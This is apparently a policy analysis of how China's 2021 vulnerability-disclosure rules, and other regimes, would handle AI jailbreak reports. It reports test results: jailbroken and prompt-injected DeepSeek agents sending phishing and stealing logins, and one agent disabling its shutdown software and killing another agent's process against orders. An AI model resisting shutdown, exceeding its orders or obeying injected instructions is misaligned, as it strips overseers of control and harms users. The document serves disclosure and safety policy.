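The researcher has real control only over timing. If she gives DeepSeek N days' notice before publishing, and DeepSeek takes its full two days to report the flaw to MIIT, the ministry has the report N − 2 days before the public does. With 30 days' notice, the ministry gets 28 days. With two days' notice it gets none, but DeepSeek has almost no time to address the jailbreak. A researcher who distrusts the ministry therefore has a reason to give short notice, which would put DeepSeek's users at risk.

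A researcher could send the provider a general description of the flaw and hold back the exact prompt. This would slow the repair, and the provider would still have to report the flaw, since its duty starts when someone informs it of one.

She may not need to worry much, since an intelligence service has little need for a jailbreak of a model it can download. Her report would be more sensitive if foreign companies had built agents on DeepSeek's weights, or if the same prompt also worked on models made elsewhere.

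### A jailbreak that works on several models

Lin now tries her prompt on OpenAI's model and on a Chinese chatbot, and it works on both. She may write to both Anthropic and OpenAI, because each model has its own weakness and each developer is therefore the provider of a flawed product. Flaws in shared software components are harder in this respect, because it is unclear which providers a finder may tell.

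She hasn't tested Google's model, though, and may not know whether she can warn Google. The exception for network product providers doesn't say that they must provide the affected product. Read literally, it would let her send the prompt to any foreign company that makes hardware or software, including a router manufacturer, which can't be what the drafters wanted. On a narrower reading, she has to show that Google's model has the flaw before she tells Google. A quick test would usually show whether it does, if she can access the model.

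Under the narrow reading, Lin could break the rules without noticing. Researchers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because reading thousands of them takes too long. If Lin asks OpenAI's model whether Claude's answer is harmful, she sends an unpublished jailbreak of Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI is just another overseas organisation until she knows that the prompt also works on its model. She could avoid the problem by running the grading model on her own computer.

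She would also have to contact the developers one by one, since she may not go through CERT/CC or a foreign industry body.

The order in which Lin emails the companies matters because one of them is Chinese. Once that company knows about the prompt, MIIT will have it within two days, and the same prompt gets past the refusals of two American models. Anthropic and OpenAI might reasonably ask Lin to write to the Chinese company last. She could agree, because the regulations only encourage finders to notify providers and set no deadline. The Chinese company's users would then stay exposed longer than anyone else's.

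### What Chinese researchers publish

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that describes itself as independent and draws its core members from Tsinghua University, published results that the regulations, read strictly, might have delayed. The group ran 34 evaluations of an AI agent powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), it tested whether the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people.

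The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In one long task it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour in normal use may differ.

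Fangcun finished testing on 25 October, and the press had the results on the 27th. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days. If Fangcun had thought these behaviours were vulnerabilities, it would have had to wait for a remedy or go through two ministries before publishing. The most likely explanation is that it didn't, and the regulations support that view. In the shutdown test, the model misbehaved without anyone exploiting it, which is far from the ordinary meaning of 漏洞 ("vulnerability").

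For the same reason, the report reveals little about jailbreaks. Geo News also called it an unusual case of a Chinese group publicly assessing a domestic model. Such assessments may be unusual because few groups in China do this work, because testers depend on the companies they would be criticising, or because people are cautious about the law. One published report isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

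Jailbreak papers by researchers at Chinese universities would be a better test. The useful details are whether a paper names a foreign model, whether it releases working prompts, and whether the researchers told the developer first. If many papers released prompts that still worked and nobody got into trouble, it would be hard to argue that officials apply the publication rule to jailbreaks. Article 9(7) would be harder to test this way, because readers can't normally tell from a paper when a foreign co-author first saw the prompt. A count of papers would also leave out any that researchers decided not to write.

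Enforcement would be clearer evidence, but there is no widely known case of a researcher being punished for sending a jailbreak abroad. The nearest precedent is Alibaba Cloud's suspension over Log4j, and MIIT's reported complaint in that case wasn't about the email to Apache.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

Foreign researchers can test Chinese models and publish what they find without asking anyone in China. In the most prominent example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, released an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

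The main jailbreak result in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concerns R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) adds some figures.

| Test | DeepSeek | US models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
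| Detailed answers on phishing, malware and other restricted uses after public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% | Ticong |
| Hijacking tests in which the agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |

The figures in the first two rows are slightly inconsistent, since 94% is outside the range of 95 to 100%, but they may measure different things. Both show that jailbroken DeepSeek models answered nearly every request. DeepSeek models were also much easier to hijack by prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

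The size of the gap depends partly on how CAISI ran the models. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' services. That can be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, whose weights are public, but it can hardly be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4. Developers can add filters to a hosted model that a downloaded copy lacks, which could explain some of the difference between 94% and 8%. DeepSeek's own chatbot may have filters too. CAISI's method is the right one for assessing the risk of criminals running the weights themselves, but it isn't a fair comparison of the chatbots most people use.

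CAISI described its results more cautiously than the officials who announced them. MeriTalk, a US government technology publication, reports that the centre called the results preliminary and wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman who hoped the findings would help a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether the centre was free to reach a conclusion favourable to Chinese models.

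Other results suggest that the weakness was real. The network equipment maker Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking method on 50 harmful requests, and SecurityWeek reports that all of them succeeded against DeepSeek's model, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1. The success rates for the remaining models ranged from 36% to 96%, so at least one other model did nearly as badly as DeepSeek's.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported better results for another Chinese company's downloadable model. The model refused most malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. However, it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did. The assessment notes that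 CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so the developer's service might give different results, and that anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards. The 94% figure therefore applies to DeepSeek's 2025 models, not to Chinese models in general.

Beijing's statements about DeepSeek have mostly concerned American bans, imposed before and after the evaluation. In March 2025, after bureaus of the US Commerce Department reportedly barred DeepSeek from government devices, the foreign ministry objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", according to *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues* (Zhou, 2025), a China Daily article. In October 2026, after the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, the ministry used almost the same words, as Global Times' *China consistently opposes overstretching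 concept of natl security* reports. The ministry did not address the jailbreak figures in either statement. The October order cited the risk of sensitive data reaching China, which is a separate issue from how readily a model answers harmful requests.

The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called for full use of the two countries' AI dialogue. The order might also affect research. CAISI is part of a civilian agency and has to run Chinese models to test them, so it would need an exemption if the order covered its test servers.

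If Article 9 covered jailbreaks, a Chinese institute would be less free than CAISI to publish the same kind of evaluation of American models. CAISI used public jailbreaks, so it gave attackers no new technique. The Chinese institute could do the same and argue that it had no unpublished vulnerability to report. But a regulator could reply that a known jailbreak's success against a particular model is new information, and then the institute would have to wait for the American developers to act before publishing the models' scores.

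### American companies limit sharing too

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft warns some security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can prepare protections for their customers. In July 2025 it cut back what the program's Chinese members receive. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying that the change applied to countries where companies are "required to report vulnerabilities to their governments".

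The change followed a wave of attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The security news site teiss reports that Microsoft told members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Some experts concluded that a member had probably leaked the details. Beijing denied involvement in the hacking.

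The timing suggests a leak, but 13 days passed between the first notice and the first known attempt to exploit the flaws, and hackers could have found them independently. How the hackers found them remained unclear, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Even proof that a member leaked the flaws wouldn't show that MIIT had passed on a compulsory report.

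Microsoft's reason also doesn't quite fit the 2021 regulations. A Chinese security company isn't SharePoint's provider, so it has no duty to report a SharePoint flaw to MIIT. Microsoft may have read the duty too broadly. Or it may have decided not to rely on the distinction, given that many Chinese security companies have separate agreements to supply flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database.

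Microsoft now gives partners in countries with mandatory disclosure general information six hours before its monthly updates, and no proof-of-concept code. Partners without such a duty can get guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced ones five days ahead. If a company with five days' notice reported to its government after two days, officials would have the information three days before the fix. With six hours' notice, a report made after two days would arrive once the fix was out. The limit works whatever officials intend to do with the report. It also gives Chinese security companies six hours to prepare protections for customers in China, without the code that would help test them.

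AI developers have built their own closed circle. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 all its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about serious risks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

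- flaws in models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as groups trying to get unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or cyberattacks

Only member firms could receive information shared through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks by February 2026. It also announces a plan to try sharing with companies outside the group, starting with other frontier AI developers. Members may also brief governments, but this is voluntary (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

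The Forum's arrangement leaves out xAI and every university as well as DeepSeek, so it isn't aimed at China. It also had to avoid breaking competition law and exposing trade secrets. But if a Chinese developer applied to join, the other members could reasonably refuse on the same ground as Microsoft did. If the developer found that a jailbreak shared by another member also worked on its own model, it would know of a flaw in its own product and might have to report it to MIIT within two days.

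### Whether Chinese safety research would be isolated

Supporters of the regulations could argue that Article 9(7) preserves the most important kind of sharing, which is reporting to the developer. A jailbreak does harm until the developer blocks it, and Lin may always tell the developer. She can also receive anything from abroad and discuss any flaw once it is public. The clause would only keep unfixed attacks from people who can't fix them, which is similar to what researchers are already expected to do under coordinated disclosure.

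That argument is strong for a hosted model with a responsive developer. It is weaker when the developer ignores a researcher's report, because Article 9(7) lets her tell the developer but closes most other channels, including those to people who could put pressure on it. It is weakest for models that anyone can download, where a researcher can help most by warning the people who run them and having others check her findings.

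The clause would mainly hurt research on attacks, where people need to see the exact prompt. Chinese laboratories could almost certainly still discuss dangerous capabilities with foreign ones, and they could probably discuss models that resist shutdown too. Many safety researchers consider such findings more important than any single jailbreak, so it is also an overstatement to say that the clause would cut Chinese researchers off from the rest of the field.

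The two-day reporting duty could harm Chinese developers more than Article 9(7)'s limits on sharing flaws abroad, because it gives foreigners a reason not to share flaws with them. American developers might withhold jailbreaks even from a Chinese company that followed the law carefully and never leaked a prompt, because the company would have to report them. American policy can also discourage sharing, independently of Chinese law. The steepest measured fall in Chinese bug reports to Microsoft came in 2020, just after the US government restricted trade with Qihoo 360.

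Uncertainty may matter as much as either rule. If a student asks her university whether she may send a jailbreak to a co-author abroad, the university gains nothing by saying yes. MIIT could remove much of this uncertainty by stating whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities. Until it does, some researchers will share freely because nobody has objected, while others will quietly choose a different topic.

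## Other ways to organise the reporting of AI flaws

Lin could learn from an MIIT notice whether the 2021 regulations cover jailbreaks, but the notice wouldn't make two-day reporting or the limits on publication suit jailbreaks any better. Other reporting systems have different rules on the questions each system must address: what event triggers a report, who must make it, who is told first, when the public learns of the flaw, and what protects the person who found it.

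The table compares the Chinese rules with ordinary coordinated disclosure, a newer proposal and three recent laws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, proposes a way to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software, requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents.

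| System | Trigger | Who must report | Who hears first | When the public learns | Protection for the finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 regulations | A flaw in a product | The provider, within two days | The provider, then MIIT | After a remedy, with a narrow exception | None specified |
| Ordinary coordinated disclosure | A flaw | Nobody | The provider | After a fix or a deadline | Whatever the provider promises |
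| The Longpre proposal | Any AI flaw | Nobody | Affected developers, through a coordination centre | Through the centre's public record | Promises not to sue or ban good-faith testers |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploitation of a flaw, or a severe incident | The manufacturer, within 24 hours | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | No fixed date, but the manufacturer warns affected users | None in the reporting duty |
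| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A serious AI incident | The developer, normally within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | A state office | Through summaries by the state | None for outside testers |

### Flaws that are not vulnerabilities

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), the forerunner of the Longpre proposal, starts from the fact that people expect AI models to make mistakes. Telling a spam filter's developer about one missed junk email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to some extra training. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get junk email past the filter.

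They define a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. This includes bias and other problems that a security engineer wouldn't call vulnerabilities. The definition only works if the developer has said what the model is for, so their system has four parts:

1. The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that sets out the model's purpose and limits.
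2. If people commonly use the model for something the card leaves out, the scope expands to include that use.
3. When someone reports a flaw, an automated process tries to reproduce it.
4. If the developer and the finder disagree, an independent panel decides.

The expanding scope stops a developer from avoiding reports by describing its model narrowly. For example, a company could say its chatbot is only a writing aid, even though half its users ask it about their health. The panel is there because both sides can misuse statistics. A finder can pick ten bad answers out of thousands, and a developer can dismiss a sound report by saying the model is within its normal error rate, a claim outsiders can't check.

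Under this system, nobody would have to decide whether Lin's jailbreak is a vulnerability. If the model card said that the chatbot refuses requests about explosives, a prompt that reliably gets it to answer them would reveal a flaw. The word "unexpected" is a weak point, though, because a developer could reply that it always expected some jailbreaks to work. *FLARE-AI*, a later project that Ghosh also worked on, drops the word and counts as a flaw any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the system's safety or security.

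### One report for every affected developer

Longpre told a reporter that AI flaw disclosure is "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. People either email a flaw to one developer and hear nothing more, or post it on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the three parts of the researchers' proposal: a standard flaw report, legal protection for testers and a coordination centre. The proposal has 34 authors, according to the Knight Institute at Columbia University.

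The report form borrows from software security the details that help a developer reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The accompanying rules forbid testers from harming users and require them to protect people's privacy and report responsibly. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers said they need to know the model, its version, where the finder was, and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. If Lin wrote only that "the chatbot" had answered, the company might test a version with different filters and conclude that nothing was wrong.

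Many AI companies use legal restrictions to discourage outsiders from probing their models. Under the proposal, they would offer a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and a technical one, meaning a promise not to ban their accounts. The technical safe harbour would address Lin's fear of losing access to Claude. Neither would change her position under Chinese law, since an American company can only give up its own claims against her.

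The most ambitious part is the Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a centre could route reports by tagging each one and letting organisations subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency might subscribe to every flaw that affects cybersecurity. If Lin's prompt worked on five companies' chatbots, one report with five tags would reach all five developers.

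But a government agency that subscribed would learn of flaws before developers had fixed them, and tagging doesn't control what the agency does next. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose has the same problem. It would notify all affected developers and "relevant government entities" at the same time, under an embargo that gives developers a reasonable time to fix the flaw. If a fix took 18 days, an agency would have the jailbreak for all 18, compared with 16 for MIIT under a two-day rule. The proposal is still safer, because once the embargo ends the finder may publish and the clearinghouse reports how long each developer took.

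*FLARE-AI* avoids part of the problem by not storing reports centrally. The person who found the flaw fills in a form, downloads the finished report and chooses who receives it. *FLARE-AI* acknowledges that centralising information about flaws would create a target for attackers.

### What developers have adopted

The coordination centre exists so far only as a prototype. *FLARE-AI* released a working demo on 1 July 2026, but the demo can deliver reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The form has six required fields and shows others only when they are relevant. It also asks at the start whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Because merely possessing such material can be a crime, the form directs those reporters to the authorities instead of accepting it.

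*FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 existing reporting systems of the kind the prototype is meant to connect. Only three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. One form has seven fields and another has 53. The survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although members of the Frontier Model Forum say they exchange jailbreaks. Both could be true if the exchange started recently or outsiders can't see it.

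Legal protection for researchers has advanced further. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies can use to authorise good-faith testing of their systems (HackerOne, 2026). It is meant to cover people who study unintended behaviour as well as conventional security researchers, according to CyberScoop. It protects them only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in its success.

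Anthropic has gone furthest in opening a programme for reporting jailbreaks, but it covers only those that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government's action over Fable 5, and accepts reports from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, and may publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

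The timing of publication could still cause trouble. Anthropic says on HackerOne that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it has given written permission. The clause sets no deadline, so a researcher who followed it literally would need the company's consent to publish, much as Lin does under Article 9. Anthropic tells researchers in the same terms to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, which had a 180-day limit in 2022, and it is unclear which rule would prevail. However, a researcher who ignored Anthropic's wishes would have far less to fear than one who broke the Chinese regulations.

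Anthropic is much less open about jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons than about those for cyberattacks. Participants in its bounty programme for them need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has fixed, and Anthropic grades submissions at its own discretion using an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. They think Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks because of outside pressure, more than because of the severity of the risk. The order of events supports this explanation, but it is a single case. There are also better reasons to keep a working recipe for a nerve agent confidential than to withhold a technique that helps programmers find bugs.

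### Europe's duty to report flaws under attack

The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Most of the law's other requirements apply from December 2027. In *Get Ready*, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) write that companies previously shared information about flaws mainly through voluntary arrangements. They expect the new duty to increase pressure on companies to tell other governments about flaws too.

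The duty covers flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines for a flaw:

- The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation.
- It sends a full notification within 72 hours.
- It sends a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available.

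A severe incident has the same first two deadlines, and its final report is due within a month.

The manufacturer reports once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the computer security incident response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it without delay to its counterparts in every other EU country where the product is available. If a company sells a router throughout the EU, all 27 member countries could soon know about an unfixed flaw in it.

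A national team may delay this onward sharing in exceptional circumstances, on justified cybersecurity grounds, including when a flaw is already going through coordinated disclosure. Under Article 16 of the Act, the manufacturer may ask for a delay, which can last only as long as strictly necessary. In the most exceptional cases, ENISA may initially receive only general information. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions on 11 December 2025. China's 2021 regulations have no equivalent provision for delay.

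The Act is also clearer about when the reporting period starts. Freshfields explains that a flaw counts as exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Addleshaw Goddard adds that a customer's complaint or a press report can be enough to make the manufacturer aware of such a flaw. The manufacturer must keep reporting after it stops supporting a product, but it doesn't have to search its old products for flaws. Organisations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they are involved in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The Act's definition of these organisations doesn't include individuals, so a volunteer who maintains a free program alone doesn't have this duty. The Chinese text doesn't make clear whether the same volunteer would have to report.

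The different trigger greatly affects what the state learns. Suppose a router company discovers a flaw on day 0, attackers start using it on day 20, the company notices at once, and a fix comes out on day 40. MIIT would receive a report by day 2 and know about the flaw for 38 days before the fix. The European authorities would receive an early warning by day 21 and know about it for 19 days. If nobody attacked the routers, the European authorities might never receive a report.

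Still, the European platform will hold reports of unfixed flaws. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, an article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law, describes it as a constantly updated registry of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses in products across Europe, and an "extraordinary target". The objection is valid but limited. Each additional national team that receives a report could also leak it, as the industry associations told Beijing in 2019.

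How much this matters depends partly on how many unfixed flaws are stored. Suppose manufacturers learn of 100 flaws a day, take 30 days to fix each one, and see attackers exploit one in 50 before the fix. A system like China's would hold about 3,000 unfixed flaws at any time, and one like Europe's at most 60. Those 60 would be unusually attractive to steal because attackers have already shown that they work. But an intelligence service would gain less from them than from secret flaws, since another attacker already has them and defenders are looking for signs of their use.

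This filter would be much less useful for jailbreaks. Most software flaws are probably never attacked, whereas people start trying to get past a popular chatbot's refusals as soon as it comes out, and its developer can see them succeed in its logs. If each success counted as exploitation, nearly every known jailbreak would need a report. These successes probably wouldn't count, because the Act's definition also requires the attacker to have exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, and a person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually a customer. An agent that leaks someone's private messages after a prompt injection fits the definition much better.

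### Waiting for an incident

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents instead of flaws. These include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a risk the law classes as catastrophic. They also include cases outside a test designed to provoke deception where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general limit of 72 hours.

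Lin's jailbreak would not trigger either law unless it contributed to such an incident. The states would therefore collect few working jailbreaks, but they would usually learn of a dangerous one too late to prevent the first harm. Other developers whose models had the same weakness would also get no warning from the reporting duty itself.

SB 53 does cover one kind of problem that the 2021 regulations miss. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to some dangerous capabilities before the public can use the model, even if no one calls those capabilities vulnerabilities.

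### Borrowing parts of the Chinese system

Someone could reject the report to MIIT and the limits on researchers and still want other parts of the 2021 regulations for AI. A legislature could require developers to accept flaw reports, keep a log of them and warn the suppliers of faulty components, without giving intelligence services access to flaws, banning publication or limiting what researchers tell foreigners.

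**Accepting reports.** The best argument for requiring developers to accept reports is how they handle them now. xAI sent only an automated reply to evidence of a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google offers a thumbs-down button that gives no acknowledgement and a legal form that promises no action. Neither lets a researcher explain a technique. Other countries already require proper channels for ordinary software. Scott and colleagues describe a 2020 US directive that gave federal agencies until March 2022 to set up disclosure programmes, and Cattell and colleagues mention similar duties for makers of medical devices and, under the Cyber Resilience Act, for software manufacturers. None of these rules requires the developer to send every flaw to the state. A law for AI would need to require someone to read and answer each report, because otherwise a thumbs-down button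 might satisfy it.

**Keeping a log.** After an incident, a log like the one the 2021 regulations require could show when a developer learned of a jailbreak and how it responded. It would also counter the incentive to ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit. However, a log that includes working prompts would leave a collection of jailbreaks on the company's servers, and a court or security agency may be able to demand it. A law could reduce this risk by requiring dates, decisions and a short description, and letting developers store the prompts separately or delete them after a fix.

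**Warning suppliers.** If Lin's jailbreak works on a tutoring app because of a weakness in the underlying model, the app's maker should tell the model's developer. The Cyber Resilience Act contains a similar duty for faulty components, so the duty doesn't depend on a Chinese-style report to the state. But it helps only along a supply chain. Developers of unrelated models with the same weakness would still need a coordination centre or direct sharing.

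Keeping the useful duties and dropping the harmful ones is easy on paper, because they are in separate clauses. If companies no longer sent reports to MIIT, the NVDB would have none to pass on to CNCERT/CC and its partners. A regulator could enforce the remaining duties by acting on complaints from researchers and inspecting a company's log when it had reason to. The separation would be much less convincing if the state still received technical details and only promised to use them for defence. China's Cybersecurity Law already contains such a promise, and outsiders can check it no better than they can check individual decisions under the US equities process.

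There is little evidence on whether the useful duties have worked in China. The studies of the 2021 regulations counted credits, database entries and zero-days, but did not measure how often Chinese companies replied to flaw reports from outsiders or how quickly they fixed the flaws. The case for these duties therefore rests mostly on experience with coordinated disclosure elsewhere.

Cary and Del Rosso argue that an American copy of China's system "would not succeed in any meaningful sense". They object to the government database, including a smaller version that would require companies reporting a flaw to MIIT to report it to CISA as well. Besides the nine-day repair times and the risk of foreign spying, they argue that the US government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks. They say industry would also resist, because pooling security companies' knowledge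 would remove their competitive advantages. They would rather speed up the assignment of CVE numbers, perhaps with a public leaderboard showing how long each organisation takes.

Some of these reasons are weaker for AI. A handful of companies run the most capable hosted models, so a government can act through them without defending thousands of private networks. The US government did so within days in the Fable 5 case. Leading developers already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, which suggests that sharing them doesn't destroy competition. An early report could also stay useful for longer, because some jailbreaks take more than nine days to block and those for downloadable models may never go away.

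It would also stay useful to attackers for longer, and theft is a bigger worry for AI because a stolen jailbreak may work without further development. Fable 5 also showed that being able to act quickly doesn't guarantee good judgement. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work.

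The case against a state database therefore holds for AI, but more because collecting the flaws in one place is dangerous than because a government couldn't use them. That case isn't an argument against requiring developers to accept reports, keep logs or warn suppliers. Cary and Del Rosso's remedy needs changing, because most jailbreaks don't get CVE numbers. A leaderboard could instead show how long each developer takes to block a reported jailbreak, similar to the statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to publish.

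Governments can also look for flaws themselves. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that are materially more capable, according to Quartz (2026). This gives officials a chance to find jailbreaks before release without making developers report every one. If they find any, they will have to decide whether to tell only Anthropic or its competitors too, and government agencies that don't test models may also want to know.
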